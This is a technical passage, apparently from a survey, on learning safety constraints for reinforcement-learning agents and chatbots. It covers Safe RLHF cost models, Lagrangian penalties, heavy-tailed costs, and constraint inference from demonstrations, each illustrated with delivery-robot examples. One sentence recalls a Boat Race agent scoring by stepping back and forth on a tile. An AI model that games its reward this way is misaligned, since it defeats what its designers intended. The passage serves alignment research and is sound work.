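Lin and Brown then gave one group's aims ten times as much data as each of the others. Again averaged over the ten weights, reward combination's task reward fell from 1.07 to 0.93 and its cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45. With a weight of 0.9, it stayed safe but did well only on tasks that resembled the dominant group's aims. Safe-VPL's task reward fell from 0.94 to 0.92 and its cost rose from 0.02 to 0.03. Safe-CPL's task reward fell from 0.92 to 0.91 and its cost rose from 0.02 to 0.04, mostly because of one environment where its cost rose from 0.03 to 0.14.

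These experiments did not meet the first theorem's condition. In one environment, clips have 64 steps and the personal reward reaches 1 per step, so $K$ would have to exceed 128. Lin and Brown used 10 because a larger penalty kept the agents from exploring. In the two environments where they examined the fitted reward under unequal data, it still scored safe clips above unsafe ones, possibly because an unsafe clip tends to contain many unsafe steps. The limit can evidently hold under weaker conditions than the theorem requires, but the theorem does not explain why.

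When Lin and Brown flipped a growing share of labels at random, constraint violations increased while task reward hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only task reward would have had no warning. Collecting fewer comparisons from each person had a similar effect, even when the total number of labels stayed the same. In a small set, a clip with one violation may appear only beside a clip with two, and the method then treats the clip with one as something the person wants. A comparison shows which of two clips is better but not whether either is acceptable, so the training data needs to include comparisons in which unacceptable clips lose to acceptable ones.

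The paper's language task is very small. The agent gets one request, to talk about a kind of pet, and picks one of two ready-made answers about birds, dogs or cats. Some answers have an offensive sentence attached. One simulated user supplies 80% of the comparisons and another supplies the remaining 20%. They rank the animals in opposite orders, but both reject the offensive answers. The new tasks reward animal rankings that neither user holds.

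| Method | Task reward | Share of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Reward combination ($\omega = 0.25$) | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Skill method | 0.75 | 0.00 |

With a weight of 0.75, reward combination avoided harmful answers but did worse on the task than the skill method. A task score of 0.75 is about the best a harmless agent could get. Half of the test pairs contain a harmful answer, and if that answer is the higher-ranked one half the time, avoiding it loses a quarter of the reward. However, the agent only had to recognise an offensive sentence added to a harmless one, which is much easier than judging a chatbot's answers in open conversation.

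Lin and Brown acknowledge that human labels may not contain the agreement their method relies on, and the data that Siththaranjan and colleagues studied give some reason to doubt that they do. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in people's judgements a reward model can explain from the answers alone. The share was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness in one version of their method, and 0.63 and 0.53 in the other. Hidden context therefore seems to have affected judgements of harm at least as much as judgements of helpfulness. One would not expect this gap if people disagreed mainly about their aims and shared a single view of what is off limits, although other differences between the two halves of the data could also produce it.

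## Penalty or limit: separating a learned cost from the reward

Suppose the delivery robot has learned a penalty of 5 points for crossing the flower bed, based on the residents' comparisons. This is enough to deter it from the 3-minute shortcut. The operator then sends the robot to another estate, where crossing the flowers saves 8 minutes. The shortcut is now worth 8 − 5 = +3 points, so the robot takes it on every delivery, although the people there care about their flowers just as much. If the designer had instead learned a separate cost of 1 per crossing and set a budget of 0, the robot would keep off the flowers on both estates.

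### When a limit is better than a penalty

A large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty, so blocking an action can work better than discouraging it. Loopholes in the reward make the problem worse. If a robot finds a way to collect 50 points without delivering anything, those points can make up for the penalties on ten crossings. Prediction errors also matter, because a robot will cross the bed if it wrongly expects to save 20 minutes by doing so. A ban on crossing applies regardless of what the robot expects to gain, but it is harder to set, because people have to understand which actions can lead to the outcome they want to rule out.

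An obvious objection is that many real constraints can be outweighed. The residents may refuse to have their flowers flattened to save 8 minutes, yet agree to it on a day when a burst pipe has closed the path.

The two approaches are closer than this dispute suggests. The standard way to solve a constrained Markov decision process is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit back into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda \geq 0$, called the Lagrange multiplier:

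$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \geq 0}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\left(J^c(\pi) - \alpha\right)$$

Here $J$ is expected reward, $J^c$ is expected cost and $\alpha$ is the budget. $\lambda$ rises while the robot exceeds the budget. On the first estate, any $\lambda$ above 3 stops the crossings; on the second, it must exceed 8. To choose a fixed penalty, a designer has to know in advance how much the robot could gain by breaking the limit, whereas the Lagrangian method finds the necessary weight during training. The 8 points needed on the second estate also equal the minutes that one permitted crossing would save, so the operator can tell the residents how much time the robot loses to their limit and ask whether they still want it.

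### Safe RLHF: one model for help, another for harm

This method needs a cost function, and Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) learned one for chatbots from human judgements in *Safe RLHF*. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer ranks higher for helpfulness, but a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. If workers gave only one overall ranking, they would have to decide how much each quality matters, and the reward model would learn that trade-off.

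Workers agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time, respectively) than when they gave one overall ranking (61.7%). About a third of safety judgements still conflicted, so a cost model, like a reward model, can contain an unlabelled mixture of views.

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. The cost model $C$ learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. For each pair, let $y^+$ be the more harmful answer and $y^-$ the less harmful one, and let $s$ be +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss is

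$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left[\log \sigma\!\left(C(y^+) - C(y^-)\right) + \log \sigma\!\left(s^+ C(y^+)\right) + \log \sigma\!\left(s^- C(y^-)\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The first term gives the more harmful answer the higher cost. The other two push unsafe answers above 0 and safe answers below it. An unsafe answer with a cost of 2 adds only 0.13 to the loss through its label, but with a cost of −2 it adds 2.13. Dai and colleagues interpret the label as one more comparison, against an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the boundary and costs 0.

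They first wrote the limit as a cost of at most 0 for every answer. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead, with an adjustable offset $d$:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R(y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(y)] + d \leq 0.$$

This change weakens the limit more than it may seem to, because learned costs can be negative and very harmless answers can therefore offset harmful ones. If nine answers cost −1 each and the tenth costs 9, the average is 0 and the chatbot meets the limit with $d = 0$. The robot's budget of 0 crossings doesn't allow this, because no trip can have fewer than 0 crossings. A positive $d$ leaves some margin but doesn't stop the offsetting.

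During training, the policy and $\lambda$ take turns to change. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies a similar process to models that also handle images, gives the rule for the multiplier as

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \eta\, \lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and a moving average of the cost model's scores serves as the estimate of $J_C$. Take $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$ and an average cost that is 2 above the limit. After one update $\lambda$ is 1.22, and after another it is 1.56. If the average then drops to 1 below the limit, $\lambda$ falls back to 1.33, and the policy can again give more attention to helpfulness.

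The 2023 experiments used Alpaca-7B, a small model even then. In each of three rounds, Dai and colleagues sampled three to six answers per prompt, collected labels, fitted both models and trained the chatbot. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the chatbot and added the prompts that had produced harmful answers. The share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human judges rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89% and 80% of direct comparisons, respectively. Some of the evaluation prompts came from the same attacks as the training prompts, so the results are weaker evidence about other kinds of attack.

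Dai and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty, $R - \nu C$, with seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less led to too little harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more to too little helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still not as well as the adaptive method. The experiment included no weight between 2 and 5, which weakens the evidence for adaptation. If $\lambda$ settles at some value, a fixed penalty with that value gives the policy much the same incentives. The main practical benefit of adapting $\lambda$ may be that developers don't have to search for that value.

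Later methods keep the two models or the two kinds of label but combine them differently. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one variant that replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee and another that solves the problem by supervised learning. Its own method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost as the model generates an answer.

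### Why a ranking cannot set a limit

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between costs, so costs of 1, 2 and 4 predict the same choices as costs of −3, −2 and 0. But the first set exceeds a budget of 0 on average, while the second stays within it. Adding a constant to every reward often leaves the best policy unchanged, so a reward often doesn't need a fixed zero point. A limit does need one, which is why Dai and colleagues added the safety labels.

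Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparisons can overwhelm those labels. In their toy case, two answers are both labelled safe, but people always judge $y_2$ to be slightly more harmful than $y_1$. Pandit and colleagues fix the cost of $y_1$ at −0.9. With $N$ comparisons and $K$ label terms, the part of the loss that depends on $C_2$, the cost of $y_2$, is

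$$\mathcal{L}(C_2) = -N \log \sigma(C_2 + 0.9) - K \log \sigma(-C_2).$$

The comparisons push $C_2$ up and the labels push it down. Setting the derivative to zero gives the balance point:

$$\frac{N}{K} = \sigma(C_2)\left(1 + e^{\,C_2 + 0.9}\right).$$

At $C_2 = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 0.525 × 3.72 ≈ 1.95. So with more than about two comparisons per label, $y_2$ gets a cost above 0.1, on the unsafe side, although people labelled it safe. Five answers form ten pairs, or two per answer, and this ratio grows with the number of answers.

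The result depends on how often each label counts. Pandit and colleagues count it once per answer, but the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both labels with every pair. Each comparison that pushes $C_2$ up then comes with a label that pushes it down, so $N/K$ is 1 and the balance point is −0.45. Under that loss, $C_2$ can never settle above zero while the answers ranked safer than $y_2$ have negative costs. The toy case also relies on holding the cost of $y_1$ at −0.9. With two comparisons per label, $C_2$ is back below zero once the cost of $y_1$ falls below −1.1, and both the comparisons and the labels push the cost of $y_1$ down. The example is still relevant to anyone who stores labels and comparisons separately and weights them by how many there are.

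Their empirical evidence is more worrying than the toy case. They used the Safe RLHF cost model to score 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF chatbot. It passed only 94, whereas human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe. Pandit and colleagues attribute this gap to the model's sensitivity to keywords. For example, it flagged an answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith rather than try to pick a lock. But since the model flagged nearly everything, its zero point could also be in the wrong place for these prompts, in which case moving the threshold would fix much of the problem.

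Their own cost model learns from 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe and uses no comparisons. They also replace the adaptive multiplier with a large fixed weight that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit:

$$\text{maximise } J_R - \lambda \max(J_C, 0).$$

If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ and $\lambda \geq R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the best policy provably exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. The penalty then works as an approximate limit, because exceeding it by more than $\epsilon$ would lose more than the system could gain. If a trip's reward lies between 0 and 60 and the operator tolerates one crossing per hundred trips, $\lambda$ must be at least 6,000. The guarantee applies only to the average learned cost.

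In practice, Pandit and colleagues used much smaller weights. A fixed weight of 30 kept every answer within the limit but made many safe answers less helpful. With an adaptive weight between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts exceeded the limit. When human judges compared the new chatbot with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, it scored 59% on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, with ties counted as half a win. The chatbot had both a new cost model and a new penalty, so the comparison does not show which helped.

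### When a few bad runs dominate the average

Even a cost model that ranks every run correctly and puts zero in the right place can misjudge whether a policy meets its limit. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that real costs are often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few runs are far worse than the rest. For example, a robot that has hit one obstacle is often badly placed and soon hits more. Such runs can dominate the average cost, which is what the limit applies to.

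This example has four trips and a true limit of 20 on average cost. The table shows two possible sets of true costs that would produce the same ranking and safety labels.

| | Trip 1 (safe) | Trip 2 (safe) | Trip 3 (unsafe) | Trip 4 (unsafe) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost, heavy tail | 10 | 15 | 25 | 90 | 35 |
| True cost, light tail | 10 | 15 | 25 | 30 | 20 |
| Learned cost (limit 0) | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

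According to the learned costs, the robot just meets its limit. That is correct if the true costs have a light tail, but if the tail is heavy, the true average is 75% over the limit. Li and colleagues find that standard Bradley-Terry cost models tend to produce roughly symmetric costs like these and so underestimate the average.

Their explanation is that the Bradley-Terry model is designed to learn a ranking. Consistent labels probably contribute too. In the robot and driving tests, a program labelled every pair from the true cost without error, so the comparisons gave only the order of the costs. Human labels, which are less consistent, might give the standard model more information about the tail.

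The proposed remedy is a "dead zone" above the threshold. With $\epsilon = 1$ for a run labelled safe and 0 for one labelled unsafe, the label part of the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}^{DZ}_{\text{safe}} = -\sum_\tau \left[\epsilon \log \sigma\!\left(-\hat C(\tau)\right) + (1-\epsilon)\log \sigma\!\left(\hat C(\tau) - \delta\right)\right].$$

With $\delta = 0$, this is the same label term as in Safe RLHF. With $\delta = 1$, training pushes the costs of unsafe runs above 1 instead of above 0. If training raises the costs of the two unsafe trips in the table to 2 and 3, the average learned cost becomes 0.5. That exceeds the limit, so the policy has to become more cautious.

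A further term in the loss, called the signal-to-noise term, encourages the cost model to spread its scores out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SNR} = -\zeta\, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat C(\tau))}{\mathcal{H}(p(\mu))}.$$

The numerator is the variance of the learned costs in a batch, the denominator is the entropy of the preference labels, and $\zeta$ is a weight. If every run gets nearly the same cost, the policy receives little guidance on how to reduce it. Li and colleagues show that the variance appears in an upper bound on the size of the policy's updates, although raising that bound does not guarantee larger updates. In a navigation task called Goal, removing the term left the final cost almost unchanged (18.4 against 18.5) but lowered the return (the total task reward) from 23.4 to 20.7. With ten times the chosen weight, training became unstable and the return dropped to 6.5.

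Training has two stages. The cost model first learns from 18,000 labelled queries collected in advance. Then, while the policy trains, 2,000 more labels on its current behaviour are used to update the cost model and adjust $\delta$, to try to match the predicted share of unsafe runs to the labelled share. Adding the second stage lowered the true cost in Goal from 22.7 to 18.5, against a limit of 20.

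The main tests used six simulated robot tasks. The first three in the table below limit how often a robot exceeds a set speed, and the other three count collisions. Each cell gives the return, then the true cost, averaged over five runs. The standard cost model is a version of Safe RLHF adapted to robots. RLSF is an earlier method that learns whether each step is safe.

| Task (limit) | True cost known | Dead-zone method | Standard cost model | RLSF |
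|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (5) | 2619 / 4.8 | 2367 / 4.7 | 2494 / 5.6 | 2084 / 3.3 |
| Walker2d (5) | 3057 / 4.9 | 2659 / 4.6 | 2807 / 4.9 | 2415 / 3.7 |
| Humanoid (5) | 5876 / 5.0 | 5247 / 4.9 | 5948 / 5.9 | 4816 / 4.1 |
| Goal (20) | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push (35) | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
| Button (40) | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

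Agents trained with the dead-zone method stayed within the limit on average in all six tasks, while those trained with the standard cost model exceeded it in five. The dead-zone method lost some return, most noticeably in Push, where its return was a third lower than that of the agent given the true cost. In Button, the standard cost model was slightly more accurate than the dead-zone one (82% against 80%), yet its policy exceeded the limit by a quarter. The policy's average learned cost was −0.5, which counted as safe under that model. Developers who check only a cost model's accuracy on individual runs would miss this failure.

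These results probably overstate how well all the methods that learned from the 18,000 stored queries would work in practice. The stored runs came from an agent trained on the true cost, which a designer who doesn't know the limit would not have. Many of the runs therefore probably lay near the real limit, where labels are most informative. Li and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on a small language model with human labels. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, their method had a harmlessness win rate of 82.1%, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF.

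### Does the dead zone recover the true tail?

Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives every unsafe run a higher cost than the standard loss does, and hence that more of the learned costs lie above any given level. This is weaker than their claim that the proofs guarantee the recovery of a heavy-tailed distribution, because the same result would hold if 1 were simply added to the cost of every unsafe run.

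In the setting of the proofs, the dead zone does little more than that. Each run's cost starts from some value and follows the gradient of the label loss. Writing $u = \hat C - \delta$ turns the dead-zone update into the standard one, started $\delta$ lower:

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \eta\left(1 - \sigma(u_t)\right).$$

At ordinary learning rates, a run that starts lower under the standard update stays lower, so $u_t < \hat C_t$. The dead-zone cost, $u_t + \delta$, is therefore always less than $\delta$ above the standard cost, $\hat C_t$. With $\delta = 1$, a shift of at most 1 cannot turn a light tail into a heavy one, because a heavy tail requires the worst runs to move much further than the mild ones. The dead zone also does the opposite of what a heavy tail requires, adding 0.245 to the upward push on a run with a cost of 0.5 but only 0.011 to the push on a run with a cost of 5.

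The full loss also includes a ranking term, which raises the costs of the worst runs when those of milder runs rise, and a signal-to-noise term, which encourages spread in the costs. But the data don't determine how far the costs of the worst runs should move. In the four-trip table, the ranking, the labels and the share of unsafe trips are the same whether the last trip has a cost of 30 or 90. A dead zone that corrects the average for a heavy tail makes the robot too cautious if the tail is light.

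In the experiments, the learned distribution moved closer to the true one. The 2-Wasserstein distance between them, which measures how far one has to shift to match the other, fell from 42.7 to 16.8 in Goal and from 78.8 to 44.3 in Button. But this distance also falls when only the average improves, so it doesn't measure the tail separately. With $\delta = 2$, the distance rose again and the policy became too cautious. A developer can use the distance to choose $\delta$ only if the true costs are available.

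Li and colleagues tested whether a stricter limit could replace the dead zone by training the standard cost model in Goal with limits of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20. The true cost fell, but they report a worse balance between return and safety than with the dead zone. This is the best evidence that the dead zone does more than tighten the limit, though it comes from a single task. They add that designers who have only labels cannot lower a limit they never wrote down. Such designers could still require the average learned cost to stay below −0.5 instead of 0, as the offset $d$ in Safe RLHF allows, and that would be the fairer comparison.

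### Learning from safety labels alone

Another option is to limit how often the system is unsafe, which does not require any estimate of how bad the worst runs are. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, take this approach with data that contain only recorded runs, each labelled safe or unsafe as a whole. They first considered learning a cost for each step and an overall budget $\hat b$, with the probability that a run is safe given by

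$$\hat P(\text{safe} \mid \tau) = \sigma\!\left(\hat b - \sum_t \hat c(s_t,a_t)\right).$$

If the budget and a run's total cost both rise by the same amount, the prediction stays the same, so many combinations of budget and cost fit the labels equally well.

Their main model therefore estimates the chance that the run is still safe after each step and scores the step by the ratio of the new estimate to the old one. If the chance that a delivery is acceptable falls from 0.98 to 0.49 when the robot drives onto the flower bed, that step scores 0.5. Ordinary steps score close to 1. This assumes that an unsafe run can't become safe again. The policy then maximises reward while keeping at least 90% of its runs safe. To simplify the calculation, Low and Kumar enforce a stricter condition on the average logarithm of the predicted chances. In simulated control tasks with scripted labels, the method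 performed nearly as well as an agent that knew the true costs and budget. Limiting the share of unsafe runs avoids the heavy-tail problem, but it counts a trip that clips one flower the same as one that flattens the whole bed.

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, AAMAS 2026) presents PreSa, a method that trains a policy without a reward model or a cost model. PreSa uses comparisons of task performance between recorded clips and a label marking each clip as safe or unsafe. It trains the policy to make the preferred clips more likely, while requiring it to raise the probability of safe clips and lower that of unsafe ones, relative to a reference policy, by enough to distinguish them. A Lagrange multiplier balances the two aims. In simulated control tasks, PreSa produced safe agents at least as often as methods that had the true rewards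 and costs. With real human feedback on driving, it completed more of the task and behaved safely more often than a version of Safe RLHF.

Leaving out the cost model removes one source of error, which matters in long tasks where small errors add up. However, PreSa's safety condition applies only to the recorded clips, so a policy can satisfy it and still act unsafely in situations the clips don't show. Developers also have no separate constraint to inspect or reuse with a new reward, which is a drawback because learned constraints tend to carry over to new tasks better than learned corrections to a reward.

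## Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Methods that learn constraints from demonstrations infer that an expert who passes up available reward probably faced a constraint. For example, the human couriers who delivered the estate's parcels before it had a robot used the paved path, which took 7 minutes, even though the shortcut over the flower bed would have taken 4. Couriers want to finish quickly, so anyone watching could guess that something ruled the bed out.

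A careful trip can therefore be informative even if nobody compares it with a careless one, because the learner can work out the alternatives itself. To do that, it has to know what the couriers were trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) usually takes the reward as known and infers only the constraints. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that different combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same demonstrations. If the couriers' reward were unknown, a preference for paving and a ban on crossing the flowers would explain their trips equally well.

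### Finding the most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the guess into a calculation. They assume that experts favour high-reward trajectories but don't always choose the best one. If $C$ is the set of forbidden state-action pairs, the probability of a trajectory is

$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}\, \mathbb{1}_C(\tau)}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta r(\tau')}\, \mathbb{1}_C(\tau').$$

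The indicator $\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory contains no forbidden pair and 0 otherwise. The normaliser $Z(C)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 0$ the expert acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always choosing the best option. This is the maximum-entropy model, which earlier work on IRL introduced.

If $N$ independent demonstrations all respect $C$, their joint probability is

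$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^N e^{\beta r(\tau_i)}.$$

The product doesn't depend on $C$, so a constraint can make the demonstrations more likely only by shrinking $Z(C)$. Forbidding a state-action pair removes every trajectory that contains it from the sum, which makes the remaining trajectories more probable. If all constraints are equally plausible in advance, the most likely one removes as much probability as possible without removing any demonstration.

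Suppose there are five routes across the estate, each minute subtracts one point, and $\beta = 1$. The table gives each route's weight relative to the path, then its probability under three sets of constraints.

| Route | Minutes | Weight | No constraint | No bed | No bed or car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the bed | 4 | 20.09 | 0.695 | 0 | 0 |
| Over a corner of the bed | 5 | 7.39 | 0.256 | 0 | 0 |
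| Paved path | 7 | 1.00 | 0.035 | 0.705 | 0.953 |
| Through the car park | 8 | 0.37 | 0.013 | 0.259 | 0 |
| Round by the road | 10 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.047 |
| Normaliser $Z$ | | | 28.89 | 1.42 | 1.05 |

A courier who cared only about time would take the path on about one trip in 29. If three recorded trips all used the path, assuming the bed is forbidden makes each trip about 20 times as likely, and the three together about 8,500 times as likely.

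The number of possible combinations of constraints grows exponentially, so Scobee and Sastry search greedily. In each round they add the single state, action or feature that removes the most remaining probability. Two routes share the feature "flower bed", so forbidding it removes 95% of the probability, whereas forbidding only the cells on the straight route removes 70%. After two rounds, the search is guaranteed to remove at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair of constraints, and the guarantee never falls below 63%, however many rounds it runs.

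The search stops when another constraint would hardly improve the match between predicted and observed trips. Scobee and Sastry measure the match by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two distributions differ. For a constraint that no demonstration breaks, the improvement equals $\ln(Z_{\text{before}}/Z_{\text{after}})$. This is 3.01 for the bed, then 0.30 for the car park and 0.05 for the road. With the threshold of 0.1 that they used for their main results, the search forbids the bed and the car park.

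The ban on the car park has little support, because couriers who were free to use the car park would still avoid it on three trips in a row 41% of the time. But the stopping rule depends only on the distribution of trips, not their number, so it accepts the ban based on three trips just as it would based on three hundred with the same distribution. Scobee and Sastry found many false constraints with a low threshold and fewer than ten demonstrations. If a fourth courier drives through the car park, the ban is no longer a candidate, and the search stops after the bed.

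Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on sixteen volunteers, who walked across a room around an obstacle. They inferred the reward from earlier walks through the empty room. The method located the obstacle but also wrongly marked three clear squares of floor as blocked. In a simulated grid, it missed a banned diagonal move because the move led away from the goal, so nobody would have made it even if it were allowed.

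The calculation needs a model of the environment in which each action has only one possible outcome. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended it to outcomes that involve chance. The original calculation also needs every demonstration to obey the constraint. If one courier crosses a corner of the bed once, "flower bed" is no longer a candidate, and only smaller bans on particular cells remain. The method also can't distinguish couriers who avoided the bed because it was off limits from couriers who never noticed the shortcut, because both would leave the same record.

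### Replacing the list with a neural network

A search through individual states works on a small board but not for a robot whose state is a list of continuous joint angles. Anwar and colleagues replace the indicator with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, whose output is near 1 for allowed pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones. A trajectory's score $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ is the product of the scores of its steps. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is then

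$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}}\, g(\tau) - \operatorname*{mean}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\, g(\tau), \qquad g(\tau) = \nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that pursues the known reward under the current constraint. The first term raises the score of whatever the expert did, and the second lowers the score of whatever the current policy does. The two cancel when the policy behaves like the expert.

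The network can make the same mistake as the greedy search. In the five-route example, the unconstrained policy crosses the bed on 95% of trips and the couriers never do, so the bed's score falls. The policy then shifts to the path and the car park. It uses the car park on 26% of trips and the couriers never do, so the car park's score falls next.

In each round of training, the policy first learns to maximise reward while keeping the expected cost, $1 - \zeta_\theta(\tau)$, below a small budget. This is an ordinary constrained problem, which Anwar and colleagues solve with the Lagrangian method. They add a bonus for randomness so that the policy matches the maximum-entropy model, and they keep the budget above zero because the network's output never quite reaches 1. The network then updates its scores using trips sampled from the policy.

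Retraining the policy after every update would be slow, so Anwar and colleagues reuse the same trips for several updates, weighting each step by the ratio of its new score to its old one. They stop when the new constraint would change the policy too much. In tests on a simulated running robot, both the weighting and the early stopping were important. Another term in the objective, $-\delta\,|1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)|$ for each demonstrated or sampled trip, pushes scores towards 1 and so favours explanations with few constraints.

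One test of ICRL resembles Boat Race, in which an agent can score by stepping back and forth on one tile. Demonstrations of full laps taught the agent to go round the track. In two other tests, simulated robots could run backwards more easily than forwards, but a constraint barred them from going more than 3 units behind the starting point. ICRL matched the expert in all three tests. So did a baseline, adapted from a well-known imitation method, that trains a network to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's and uses the network's output as a penalty.

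The two methods gave different results when Anwar and colleagues reused the constraints from the four-legged "Ant" robot on two new agents. One was the same robot with two legs disabled, and the other was a simple point-shaped robot rewarded for circling the origin. With the ICRL constraint, both agents performed as well as an expert. With the baseline's constraint, neither broke the limit, but both earned less reward than an agent that ignored the limit and had its episodes cut short as a result. The baseline had evidently forbidden far too much, which a count of violations alone would not have shown.

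Anwar and colleagues achieved the successful transfer after retraining the constraint on the Ant's two position coordinates alone, because the point robot has no legs. This helped the learner by restricting the constraint to location, but a designer who doesn't know the limit might not be able to provide that information.

### Forbidding everything the expert did not do

If a learner may forbid any set of state-action pairs, it makes the demonstrations most likely by forbidding everything absent from them. In the example, banning the bed, the car park and the road gives the couriers' trips a probability of 1. The robot could then only deliver along the paved path. A threshold or a penalty on the number of constraints makes this outcome less extreme, but it can't show which unused routes are really off limits.

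*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses demonstrations of several tasks that share a constraint. Couriers delivering to the flats behind the car park drive through it, and those delivering to the houses on the road use the road, so both routes are clearly allowed. No courier crosses the bed, even on the deliveries where that would save the most time, so a rule against crossing it remains the best explanation.

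For a single task, they treat constraint learning as a game:

$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E,\, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r - \lambda c).$$

Here $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. Training pushes the policy to collect at least as much reward as the expert, and pushes the constraint $c$ to penalize whatever the policy does more often than the expert. With several tasks, each has its own policy and multiplier $\lambda$, but all share the same $c$.

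If the true constraint is among the candidates, then after enough rounds of the single-task game, a policy trained under the learned constraint earns at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint hardly more than the expert does. The expert has to be safe but need not be optimal. When Kim and colleagues added noise to the expert's actions, the learner earned more than the expert and was just as safe, although it did not recover the constraint exactly.

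The guarantee covers only the task in the demonstrations. Kim and colleagues' theorem requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs to identify the constraint everywhere, and each expert must give up reward because of the constraint. A nine-by-nine grid with eight moves would need 648 policies. They consider this too demanding and offer a weaker result for new tasks drawn at random from the same distribution as the old ones. The number of tasks it requires grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and the square of the length of a task. It guarantees safety only on average over tasks, so a rare kind of delivery could still be unsafe.

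The main test used a four-legged robot in a maze with ten possible goals. The robot could walk through the walls, but doing so incurred a penalty it could not observe. A constraint learned from one goal included walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then averaging them, or taking the strictest value at each point, also failed. A single constraint learned from all ten sets of demonstrations roughly reproduced the maze, and the robot matched the expert's reward and safety. Because the test used the same ten goals as the training, it gives stronger support to the claim that learning from several tasks reduces false constraints than to the claim about new tasks.

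Kim and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward for every task. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) requires only the range of possible task rewards. It learns one overall reward and separates out the part that doesn't depend on the task.

### Whether constraints need their own method

ICRL solves three nested problems: finding a constraint, a multiplier and a policy. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the multiplier is unnecessary. In the game above, the constraint appears only in the product $\lambda c$. A cost of 1 per crossing with a multiplier of 8 has the same effect as a cost of 8 with no multiplier. So if the learner can choose any positive multiple of a cost function, it can set the scale without a separate multiplier.

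Their theorem requires the candidate costs to form a convex cone, which here means that every non-negative multiple of a candidate is also a candidate. Scores limited to between 0 and 1, like those of Anwar and colleagues, don't meet this requirement. If rewards and costs are also linear functions of the same features, the problem becomes ordinary IRL. The learner infers one reward that explains the expert's behaviour, then subtracts the known reward. An unbounded set of costs violates a condition that Kim and colleagues' guarantees require, but Hugessen and colleagues reply that large neural networks often violate it anyway.

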